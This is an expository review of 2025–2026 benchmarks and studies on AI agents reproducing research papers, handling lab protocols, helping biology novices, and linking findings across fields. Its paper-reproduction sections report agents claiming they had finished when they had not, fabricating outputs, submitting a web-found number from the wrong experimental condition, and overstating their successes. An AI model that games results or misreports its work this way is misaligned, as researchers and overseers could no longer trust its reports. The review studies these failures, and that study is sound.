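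In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average score in the main experiment, 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most of the models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or were stuck. A harness that didn't let them stop early raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. o1 scored 43.4% on a version that graded only the code, without running it, so writing code that looked right was evidently easier than getting results with it.

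Starace and colleagues compared o1 with eight people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning. Three people worked on each paper separately, with AI assistants if they wanted them, and only the best attempt counted. After 48 hours, the best attempts averaged 41.4% across three papers, against 26.6% for o1. The model led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

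By 2026 the best scores had risen, though much less than on CORE-Bench. Chen and colleagues reached 33.7% with GLM-5, a Chinese model, in a harness called AiScientist. AiScientist divides the work among agents that keep their plans, logs and failed attempts in shared files for later agents to use. GLM-5 scored only 22.6% in a basic harness, and GPT-5.5 scored 29.5% in Codex. Chen and colleagues used a different grading model and different hardware from the 2025 tests, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones or with the human score of 41.4%. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

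### Papers as their authors left them

CORE-Bench gives the agent working code, while PaperBench forbids the agent to use any existing code for the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues instead gave agents whatever had been released with 100 papers from another leading conference, NeurIPS 2025. Some papers came with code, data and trained models. Others came without a trained model, so the agent had to train one, or without code, so the agent had to write it.

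The agents had to reproduce one central result per paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 41% of the papers with everything available and 27% of those without a trained model. The best agent on papers without code, which ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced the result for 15%.

Agents given everything reached only 41% here, compared with nearly 100% on CORE-Bench. One reason for the gap is that Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. Another is that nobody had packaged the code to run elsewhere, so agents had to get it working on unfamiliar machines. They also had to match the number in the paper, whereas CORE-Bench compares answers with a fresh run of the code.

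Failed attempts used 29% of their computing time allowance on average, so the agents weren't short of time. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write a version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method tended to check a component before spending hours on the full experiment.

### Matching the result by any method: NatureBench

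For *NatureBench*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built 90 tasks in which agents try to match published results without seeing how the researchers got them. They started with about 5,500 articles from ten Nature-family journals, published between 2022 and 2025. AI agents did most of the filtering, and people confirmed the important corrections. To pass, a paper had to pose a problem that a machine learning program could solve, claim the best result so far on some measure of quality, and use data that anyone could download. About 200 papers passed, and problems with the data or the finished tasks ruled out all but 90.

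The agent receives a description of the problem and the data, but nothing that reveals the paper's method. It has four hours, at most one GPU and no web search. It can submit any number of answers and see how far each one is from the published result.

To compare tasks with different measures, Wang and colleagues calculate a relative gap:

g = d × (m − s) / |s|

Here m is the agent's score, s is the published score, and d is +1 if higher scores are better or −1 if lower scores are better. If the published accuracy is 90% and the agent gets 81%, g is −0.1. An agent matches the result if g is at least 0 and surpasses it if g is above 0.1. Surpassing a published accuracy of 90% would therefore require more than 99%, and surpassing 92% would be impossible.

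Of the 12 agents tested, the one running on Claude Opus 4.7 did best, matching the published result on 47.8% of tasks and surpassing it on 17.8%. Wang and colleagues analysed ten of the 12 in more detail and found large differences between scientific fields.

| Field | Tasks | Share matched by the median agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% |
| Cellular omics (large-scale measurements of molecules in cells) | 31 | 35.5% |
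| Physical modelling | 13 | 26.9% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 17.9% |

The highest figure, 60.0%, represents only three tasks out of five. Still, all ten agents scored higher and lower in roughly the same fields, so the ranking of fields isn't due to just one model.

Agents also fell further short of published results on the 15 tasks that draw on more than one field. The median gap was 21%, compared with 13% on the 75 single-field tasks, and agents matched 28.0% of results, compared with 33.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents have trouble integrating knowledge from different fields.

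That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. The mixed tasks might come more often from the harder fields, need more computing than four hours allows, or have unusually strong published results. A better test would compare mixed and single-field tasks with similar data and computing needs, or brief agents on the less familiar field and see whether their scores rose. The difference in matched results is also small, since 5.1 percentage points on 15 tasks is less than one task per agent. Nine of the ten agents had a larger median gap on the mixed tasks, but they all attempted the same 15, so a few very hard ones could have affected every agent.

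In 45.5% of the runs that matched a result, agents turned the problem into a familiar one by training a program to predict the answers from labelled examples. They followed the paper's kind of method in only 9.0% of successful runs, and reasoned about the science to find an alternative in 8.3%. The rules allow agents to use a different method, but a success achieved that way is not evidence about whether the paper's own method works.

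Seeing the method may not have helped much either. While checking the tasks, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to follow them. It came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, it fully matched the result on 33. Wang and colleagues attributed its failures to limited computing as well as limited ability, and an agent that chooses its own method can pick one that fits into four hours.

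Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the runs and rejected those in which the agent fabricated outputs or otherwise avoided solving the problem. It rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's submissions and none from the two Claude Opus models. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so this difference may partly reflect bias.

### Scientific knowledge inside the code

A script can run without errors and still contain a scientific mistake. The script for the cell experiment might treat 12 wells on one plate as 12 independent experiments. This would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because anything wrong with the plate affects all 12 wells. Noticing the mistake requires knowing how biologists use plates.

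Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MMSciCode*, tested this kind of knowledge with 624 functions (self-contained pieces of code) from the software behind 285 papers in six broad disciplines. They removed each function and asked models to rewrite it using the surrounding code and material from the paper. They then put the new version into the original software and ran an average of seven tests on it.

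GPT-5.4 scored highest among models that had to answer in one go, with 59.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55.6% in one go but 88.8% as an agent in Claude Code, where it could inspect other files, run its code and fix errors. Human specialists with access to reference material scored 86.7%, but they attempted only 30 problems, so the two-point difference is weak evidence that the agent is better.

Xia and colleagues attribute 9% of the errors they analysed to a lack of scientific knowledge, such as breaking physical conservation laws or misapplying statistical assumptions. Another 19% came from misunderstanding the paper's algorithm, and 33% from incompatibility with the software environment. The 9% may understate the problem, because a crash can hide scientific mistakes in the same code. The tests also treat the original function as correct, so if it contains a statistical mistake, a model would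 have to repeat that mistake to pass.

### Where paper and code disagree

A model can also look for discrepancies between a paper and its code by reading them side by side. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real discrepancies from users' complaints and published reproduction attempts, and had GPT-5 plant 543 more in other projects.

In one real case, a paper describes adjusting a signal inside a neural network by multiplying it by one number and adding another. The code first squeezes both numbers to between 0 and 1. The network in the paper could double the signal, reverse it or shift it downwards, while the one in the code can only shrink it and shift it upwards. Both versions would run, and nobody could tell from the results alone which one produced them.

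Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best of the 22 models, finding 46.7% of the real discrepancies. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also helped to verify the collection, but that task was easier because it was given a description of each discrepancy to check. Models had particular trouble when the paper had left something out, perhaps because there was no sentence to compare with the code. They also did worse with long inputs and with papers that weren't in their training data. These models only read the code, and an agent that could run it might find more.

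Some tools look for mistakes in the code alone. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes one that checks scientific programs for methodological errors. The tool was 97.7% accurate on purpose-made test files and 62% accurate on code from published papers. For code that trains AI models, only 11% of its warnings were correct. Researchers would probably stop using a tool that gave about nine false alarms in every ten warnings.

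Even the files that authors release with a paper can contradict it. Salunkhe and colleagues found that in seven of the 100 papers they examined, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the text. An agent will therefore run a different experiment depending on whether it follows the files or the text.

### What a successful reproduction proves

If rerunning a paper's code on the same data produces the reported number, that is strong evidence against a typing error or an invented result. But the script for the cell experiment would report a 20% gain on every run, even if it handled the control wells unfairly. Siegel and colleagues state that CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the code's output, not whether the paper's results are correct.

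Rebuilding the method from the text is a stronger test, because a separately written program is unlikely to contain the same bug as the original code. The new program can still repeat a flaw in the method itself. For example, if the method described in the paper drops the edge wells from the treated group only, a faithful reconstruction will too.

An agent can also report a number without testing the claim. In one run that Nadgir and colleagues examined, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of a broken link. Instead of repairing the link, it searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experimental condition. Among the 400 runs in RECLAIM, agents ran the wrong experiment in 46, measured the wrong released model or file in 38, and repeated a number supplied with the code in nine. A grader who checked only the final number could have accepted some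 of these runs.

Salunkhe and colleagues used a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, to trace each reported number to the run that produced it. The agents' own reports of success were unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes where the auditor counted 10, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 where the auditor counted 27.

Failure is also hard to interpret. In 76 of the RECLAIM runs, the agent appeared to follow the method but got a result too far from the paper's. The cause could have been an error by the agent, a different random seed, different hardware or an error in the paper. Nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines to find out.

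Having several teams check the same paper helps, though they don't always agree. More than 1,200 people used coding agents to check papers from ICML 2026, according to an online summary of Abid's 2026 blog post, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Different teams reached conflicting results for 242 of the 2,226 papers.

Even if the teams agreed, the data file they all start from could contain errors. If a technician swapped the treated and untreated wells while filling the plate, every rerun of the analysis would reproduce the mistake. The only written clue might be in the protocol or the laboratory's notes.

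## Turning written protocols into laboratory work

A computer runs a program as written, but a person in a laboratory has to interpret a protocol. Even a correct protocol can fail because a beginner misjudged a step that its writer thought too obvious to explain.

### What makes a protocol hard to follow

Diluting a dye is one of the simplest jobs in a biology laboratory. Someone mixes yellow food colouring with an equal volume of water, mixes part of the result with water again, and repeats this to make a row of samples, each half as concentrated as the one before. A machine then measures how much light each sample absorbs, which shows its concentration.

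A protocol might use one line to describe diluting a dye across a row of samples: transfer 100 microlitres (µL, millionths of a litre), mix, repeat. The order matters because transferring before mixing carries over too much dye or too little. Timing matters too, since small open samples lose water and become more concentrated. If someone substitutes a new bottle of dye that is twice as strong as the old one, every sample in the row will also be twice as strong.

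Small errors in quantity add up. Suppose a beginner dilutes a dye solution repeatedly, each time adding 97 µL of the previous sample, instead of 100 µL, to 100 µL of water. Each dilution then leaves 97/197 = 0.492 of the previous strength instead of 0.5, which adds an error of about 1.5%. After four dilutions the sample is about 6% too weak.

Avoiding such errors takes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and rarely write down. For example, the plunger of a standard pipette has two stopping points, and a beginner who draws up liquid from the wrong one will take too much. Experienced biologists can feel the difference and may not think to mention it.

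In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked novices to prepare 15 dilutions of the same dye, with errors of no more than 5%. So few succeeded at first that on the second day the organisers relaxed the limit to 10% for anyone who wanted to move on to other tasks.

Laboratory robots move more steadily than people, but they need even more explicit instructions. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes a system that has to specify each device's actions, the quality checks, and how to revise the plan when a result is unexpected. The system stores experts' feedback and the outcomes of earlier experiments for later use, which could be one way to record tacit knowledge.

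### Finding planted mistakes

In LAB-Bench, a 2024 test of practical biology skills, models had to find errors in protocols by choosing from a list of possible answers. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) removed the list. It has more than 1,900 tasks, 125 of them about protocols.

To make a protocol task, an expert takes a working protocol and plants an error that would clearly ruin the experiment, such as a wrong incubation temperature. The expert then describes the failed result and asks the model what caused it. The protocols are longer than those in LAB-Bench, and in some tasks the model has to find the error in a PDF of the published protocol. Some of the other protocols have never been published, so a model can't find the error by remembering the original.

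Every model did worse on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, with accuracy falling by 26 to 46 percentage points depending on the model and the type of task. That range covers all the task types the benchmarks share, not just protocols. The models included GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all now about a year old. Laurent and colleagues changed the questions, the answer format and the source material together, so it's hard to tell how much each change contributed. But a scientist with a failed experiment doesn't get a list of possible causes to choose from, so the lower scores are probably the better guide to how models would do in the laboratory.

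Models also had much more trouble finding information in a paper's supplementary files than in its main text, even with web search. This matters for protocols because many authors put their detailed methods in the supplement.

The protocol tasks are easier than real troubleshooting in one respect, because the protocol is known to contain an error. In a laboratory, the protocol may be fine and the fault may lie with a pipette or a bottle of dye. Laurent and colleagues also tell models to name only one error, because models tend to suggest several changes. This makes the answers easier to grade, but it hides a tendency that would slow work in a laboratory, where each suggestion might take days to test.

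### Scoring a protocol that a model has written

Protocol writing is harder to grade because two good protocols for the same job can differ in wording and detail. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) breaks protocols into parts that software can compare and score. The researchers used these scores and a dataset built from about 12,000 protocols in 27 areas of biology to train a model called Thoth.

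Thoth first reasons about the task. It then writes each step as a short record of the action, objects and conditions, such as "add, TEMED, 0.5 µL". Finally, it turns the records into ordinary sentences and adds safety notes. The scoring software rejects an answer if it has the wrong format or if the sentences omit more than 5% of the records' content. It compares the remaining answers with a reference protocol in three ways.

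It begins with the number of steps. If the answer has d steps more or fewer than the reference, the score is:

cos(πd / 2M) if d is less than M, and 0 otherwise

M is 60% of the number of steps in the reference, rounded down, with a minimum of 1. If the reference has 10 steps, M is 6, so an answer with 8 steps scores cos(π/6), or about 0.87, and one with 4 or 16 steps scores 0. Long-winded steps reduce the score further.

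The software also checks the order of the actions. To measure the protein in cells, a biologist might harvest them, break them open, spin the mixture in a centrifuge and then take the measurement. An answer that puts the measurement before breaking the cells open is in the wrong order. One that leaves out the centrifuge but keeps the other steps in order still counts as a partial match.

The software judges meaning by pairing matching actions and checking whether their objects and conditions agree. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a protocol combines 5 mL of gel solution with 25 µL of APS and 2.5 µL of TEMED, which make the gel set. A scientist who needs only 1 mL should divide everything by five. GPT-4o correctly reduced the APS to 5 µL but also gave 5 µL for the TEMED, ten times too much. Thoth gave the correct 0.5 µL. Both answers had four steps, so counting steps would not have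 revealed the mistake.

Even the correct answer leaves out some tacit knowledge. Half a microlitre is close to the smallest amount an ordinary pipette can measure, so an experienced biologist might make a bigger batch and throw most of it away. The scoring software would penalise this for departing from the reference.

According to Sun and colleagues, Thoth beat both commercial and open models on step count, order and meaning. They had trained it to do well on these measures, which gave it an advantage. The scores measure only how closely an answer matches one accepted protocol, so a good alternative could score badly. Finding out whether a new protocol works still takes an experiment.

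### Protocol work in LifeSciBench

*LifeSciBench*, an OpenAI benchmark by Liu, Ho and colleagues, uses rubrics instead of a single reference answer. 173 scientists wrote its 750 tasks, which have an average of 25 scoring criteria each. Two of its seven categories include protocol work. "Design and optimization" includes designing protocols, and "validation and operations" includes troubleshooting and quality control. Both categories also include other work, and Liu and colleagues don't report a separate score for protocols.

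A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for the life sciences, passed 36.1% of the tasks, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5 and 23.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI built the test and also makes some of the models tested, including GPT-5.5.

GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or web links. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Partial credit helps measure progress, but an experiment can fail because of one missing step.

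A model can also pass despite making a serious mistake. In one validation task, researchers compared liver samples from patients and healthy people but spread the two groups unevenly across the chips used for measurement. Unless they account for this imbalance, correcting for differences between chips could distort the difference between the groups, a problem similar to the one with edge wells in the cell experiment. Pointing out that they didn't account for it earns 5 of the rubric's 68 points, so a model that missed only this would still pass with 63.

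### A robot laboratory for yeast

Running the experiments is a more direct test, and machines were doing this long before language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes Adam, a robot scientist that used formal logic to form hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose and ran experiments to test them. It credits Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. The same research later produced Eve, a robot scientist for early drug discovery.

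In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues added language models to Eve at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The new system started by searching about 60,000 facts from public databases, such as which chemicals harm yeast that lacks a particular gene, rather than by reading papers. Pattern-finding software extracted rules from these facts and linked them to measurements of amino acids in thousands of yeast strains, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. One was that yeast with less arginine, an amino acid, resists caffeine better.

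GPT-4o then designed experiments to test some of the hypotheses. One agent wrote several plans, another chose the best, and a third converted it into a file that the laboratory's software could use. Robots prepared the samples, grew the yeast for 20 hours, tracked its growth and measured the chemicals inside the cells. For most hypotheses, the experiment involved adding a nutrient to yeast under stress and checking whether it grew better or worse than expected.

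| Nutrient and source of stress | Predicted effect on growth | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine with caffeine | Worse | Worse |
| Glutamate with spermine | Worse | Worse |
| Glutamate with formic acid | Worse | Better |
| Glutamine with acetic acid | Better | Worse |
| Lysine with a high level of sugar | Worse | Better |
| Arginine with lithium | Better | Little change |
| Proline with lactic acid | Better | Little change |
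| Aminoadipate with formic acid | Better | Better |
| Proline with formic acid | Worse | No clear change |

Three of the nine predictions about growth were right. Each hypothesis also predicted that the added nutrient would build up inside the cells, and only the arginine and caffeine experiment clearly confirmed both predictions. In the other two experiments where the growth prediction was right, the nutrient didn't build up as expected, so the proposed explanation may be wrong.

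The wrong predictions were useful too. The system analysed its data on formic acid, found that the level of aminoadipate strongly predicted growth, and tested that substance next. Aminoadipate partly protected the yeast, which Brunnsåker and colleagues describe as a new finding. They caution that both substances are very toxic to yeast on their own, so the cells may already have been growing so badly that adding the second could do little more harm. For the last hypothesis in the table, the system found relevant data from an earlier experiment, so it didn't need to run a new one.

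Each experiment included a control nutrient that wasn't supposed to have the same effect. When glutamate seemed to protect yeast from formic acid, the control nutrient protected it far more, so the effect wasn't specific to glutamate. Unlike the script in the invented cell experiment, the software removed unusual wells according to a fixed rule and reported which ones. However, all the wells for a hypothesis were on one plate, as in the cell experiment, so the main findings would be more convincing if they were repeated on fresh plates.

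*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the university's announcement that September, calls the system a "closed-loop AI laboratory", but the paper states that the workflow isn't fully automated. People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes carried plates between machines, and moved files between computers that weren't connected. They also reviewed the safety of every experimental plan before the robots ran it. They had built the system and decided which kinds of questions it could investigate.

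The results are weak evidence of what current models could do with the same robots, because the GPT-4o version tested dates from August 2024. The language models struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes confused an increase with a decrease. Newer models would probably do better. Systems that only do computation avoid the physical work.

### Novices with a language model at the bench

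Eve needed people mainly for odd jobs. More commonly, a person does the laboratory work and a model gives advice. In a randomised trial from June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues tested whether such advice helps beginners. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques.

Seventy-seven of the participants were randomly assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Over eight weeks, everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without technical help from staff, on five tasks that started with the dye dilution and included growing human cells. Together, the tasks represented skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials couldn't cause disease.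 The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval (0.24 to 2.62) is compatible with models reducing the rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

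The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The individual tasks give some evidence of a benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller stages, the model group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them.

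Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Together, the findings suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices a small advantage, and they make a very large one unlikely.

An earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared novices using OpenAI's o1 and the internet with novices using only the internet. It had 10 participants, too few to support strong conclusions. No larger laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

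### Why written scores can mislead

Before the trial, there was good reason to expect a larger effect. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Novices can benefit from this knowledge when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on written biology tasks as novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts.

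Yet they were less accurate than the models working alone, so some of the models' knowledge evidently did not reach the user. Experts write most benchmark questions, and they know which terms to use and which details matter. A novice with a tube of cloudy liquid may not know what to ask or whether the answer makes sense.

Text is also a poor way to teach movements. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Around 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image to one. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, although this could be because those who were struggling asked for more help.

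Tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. Biologists usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group did it without one. Another obstacle was bad advice from the models, which often recommended the wrong sequences or materials in the DNA assembly task. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but took about as long to request the right ones.

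That is a problem with the models' answers, and newer models could fix it without any improvement in people's lab skills. Laurent and colleagues found that web search and code execution substantially improved models' work with DNA sequences. Better use of cameras might also help with the physical work, if a model could watch someone and point out mistakes as they happened. Participants only got access to GPT-5 in August 2025, late in the trial, and today's models are much stronger.

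### Judging the risk of biological misuse

Governments and AI companies worry that models could help someone make a biological weapon. Written tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat with each new model, so they help spot dangerous knowledge early. But they probably exaggerate how much a novice could do with that knowledge in a laboratory.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence on that question, but it could mislead in either direction. The participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. The companies had also turned off the safety filters that might block ordinary users. These conditions made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. But the models are now out of date, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as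 a worst-case estimate.

People with laboratory training may be a bigger concern than novices. They already have much of the tacit knowledge and are better at recognising a wrong answer, so good written advice could help them more. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured this. Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for practical skill, so the human safety review at Chalmers is worth keeping.

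The trial therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about current models, and a high benchmark score doesn't show that a novice could carry out dangerous work. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the laboratory trials as models improve, using harmless tasks and including people with some training. They would also need more participants, or tasks that more people can finish, because another trial with only nine successes could easily miss a real effect.

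## Connecting findings from separate fields

The robot laboratory at Chalmers formed its hypotheses by combining facts about one organism, yeast. Useful connections can also exist between fields whose researchers never read each other's papers. The two findings involved are already published, so discovering the connection takes no new experiment, but somebody has to notice that they fit together.

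### Swanson's scheme

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a systematic way to look for connections between findings from separate fields. If one set of papers links A to B, and another set links B to C, then A and C may be linked even though no paper mentions both.

Swanson's main example, in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten until very little blood gets through. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients tended to have thicker blood, vessels that constricted easily, and platelets (the cell fragments that start clots) that clumped readily. Papers on diet reported that fish oil had the opposite effect on all three. Here A is fish oil, B is the set of changes in the blood and vessels, and C is Raynaud's syndrome. The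 two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help patients.

The scheme produces hypotheses, which can fail in several ways. Thick blood could be a by-product of Raynaud's syndrome that plays no part in the attacks, so thinning it would not help. Fish oil might thin the blood of healthy volunteers but not of patients. The effect could also be real but too small to notice.

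DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in a double-blind trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks and tried to provoke attacks with cold water. Some patients had primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease. In 5 of the 11 primary patients who took fish oil, cold water did not bring on an attack at one of the follow-up visits, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit.

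The result is encouraging for Swanson, but it is weak evidence that fish oil works, because the gap between the groups would have halved if two of those five patients had responded differently. No large trial seems to have settled the question since.

Swanson's next well-known hypothesis, in 1988, connected magnesium and migraine through eleven indirect links. Trial results were again mixed. In 1996, Peikert and colleagues found that attacks became 42% less frequent with magnesium and 16% less frequent with a placebo, while Pfaffenrath and colleagues found no benefit.

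### Why filtering is the hard part

Swanson found his connections mostly by reading. A computer can propose them much faster, but most of its proposals will be worthless.

Suppose a program collects 10,000 findings and considers every pair. There are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 50 million. If 1 pair in 100,000 is worth testing, there are 500 good leads. Even a filter that keeps all 500 and wrongly passes only 1% of the rest would return about 500,000 bad leads, so only about one in a thousand of its leads would be good. A researcher who spent ten minutes on each lead would need about 40 years of full-time work.

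To make half of the output good, the filter could pass only 1 bad pair in 100,000. Researchers could try to reach that rate by using several filters in a row. Two filters that each pass 1% of the bad pairs would leave 5,000, and a third would leave 50. But this works only if the filters make unrelated mistakes. Three language models trained on much the same text would probably pass many of the same bad pairs.

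According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, models' broad training makes them promising for analogy but also lets them produce superficially attractive connections between almost any two concepts. It recommends checking that the two cases share a formal structure, that the proposed cause is plausible, and that the analogy makes a prediction researchers can test. The proposed link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome passes all three checks, though the third required a clinical trial.

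### Searching for ideas that could transfer

Ordinary search tools look for papers on similar topics, so they are a poor first filter for useful ideas from other fields, which usually appear in papers on different topics. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how poorly these tools perform when given a research problem and asked for a paper on another topic whose idea could help solve it.

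One example is the origin of diffusion models, the type of AI behind many image generators. The 2015 paper that introduced them describes gradually converting a complicated distribution of data into a simple one. It drew on a 1997 physics paper about moving a system from one equilibrium state to another.

Jung, Kim and colleagues define an analogy by listing the objects in each problem and the relations between them. At least two objects in the first problem must have counterparts in the second, and at least one relation must hold in both problems. In the example, the complicated distribution corresponds to the initial equilibrium state and the simple distribution to the final one, and the shared relation is that the first converts into the second. These conditions are easy to meet. Even a bread recipe would satisfy them, because baking converts dough into bread. The definition therefore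 also requires the borrowed idea to help solve the original problem.

To build the test, the researchers collected papers that cite work on a different topic and used a language model to check whether the citing paper had borrowed an idea. This step removed about 91% of the pairs of papers, mostly because the citation was only background. The final test has 1,300 problems from 26 fields. In each, a tool has to rank the right paper against 150 others that look relevant but that a model classified as unhelpful.

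| Tool | Right paper in top ten | Right paper first |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 7% | 1% |
| SPECTER2, trained on scientific papers | 9% | 2% |
| BM25, which matches keywords | 16% | 4% |
| Gemini Embedding, a general search model | 26% | 10% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a language model that compares the candidates | 81% | 58% |

Search models built for scientific papers did worst on average. They mostly learn from citations, and papers usually cite others on the same topic. Training on 10,573 examples of borrowed ideas raised the best result for a search model to 70%. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from the training data.

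MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a 2026 model from Xiaomi, did far better, though it still wouldn't solve the filtering problem. If researchers accept only its first choice, they keep 58% of the good papers and about 0.3% of the bad ones. At those rates, the 50 million pairs would yield 290 good leads and about 140,000 bad ones.

The test is only a rough guide to how the model would do on real literature. The wrong papers were chosen to look relevant, so most random pairs would be easier to reject. But unlike most real lists, every list in the test contained a right answer. The papers that made these connections date from 2010 to 2025, so some may also have been in the model's training data, and the model may have reproduced the answer from them.

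### Asking scientists which ideas are good

People can make the final selection from the ideas a model generates. Frontier's *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026) describes SciMuse, which combines a language model with a map of the concepts in 58 million papers to suggest personalised research ideas. More than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 of its ideas and found about a quarter of them interesting, though a researcher may find an idea interesting without being willing to spend a year on it.

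*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) compared automated judges, which would be cheaper than human raters, with 6,749 scientists who rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The judges, which included leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models, so models can learn some of the scientists' taste.

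Evans found that scientists favoured ideas similar to their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A filter that copied these preferences might throw out the unfamiliar connections that Swanson's method is meant to find.

### What models connect in their weights

A language model's training data probably includes many pairs of related findings that no one has connected. Whether the model can connect a pair without seeing the papers again depends on the kind of connection.

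In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), Balesni and colleagues trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. One document might name a fictional person's spouse, and another might give the spouse's city of birth. The researchers then asked where the first person's spouse was born. Answering takes two steps, or hops, from the person to the spouse and from the spouse to the city. Because the people were fictional, a model could not have memorised the answer.

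Models usually got the answer right when they wrote out the intermediate step, but did no better than guessing when they had to answer immediately, even though they had learned both facts. They could combine the facts without writing out the step if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or if one fact was real and already familiar from their original training.

One possible explanation is that a newly learned fact may be available only in a model's early layers. Each token passes through a fixed series of layers, so to answer in one go, the model has to retrieve the spouse in an early layer and the birthplace in a later one. Writing down the spouse's name lets the model start again from the first layer with that name as its input, so it can retrieve the birthplace in an early layer too.

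*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, reports a seemingly opposite result. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on many separate documents, each giving the distance between a known city and a place identified only by a code number. After training, the models could often identify the place as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. In other tests, the models inferred from single flips that a coin was biased, or defined an unknown function from pairs of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but neither was reliable, and both had more trouble when the hidden pattern was complicated.

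The difference probably comes from what training rewards. Once a model treats the code number as Paris, it can predict every distance more accurately, so training pushes it towards that conclusion. In the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, linking the two facts didn't help the model predict either document. Swanson's connections are more like the link in those experiments, because a model can predict the text of papers on fish oil well without relating them to Raynaud's syndrome.

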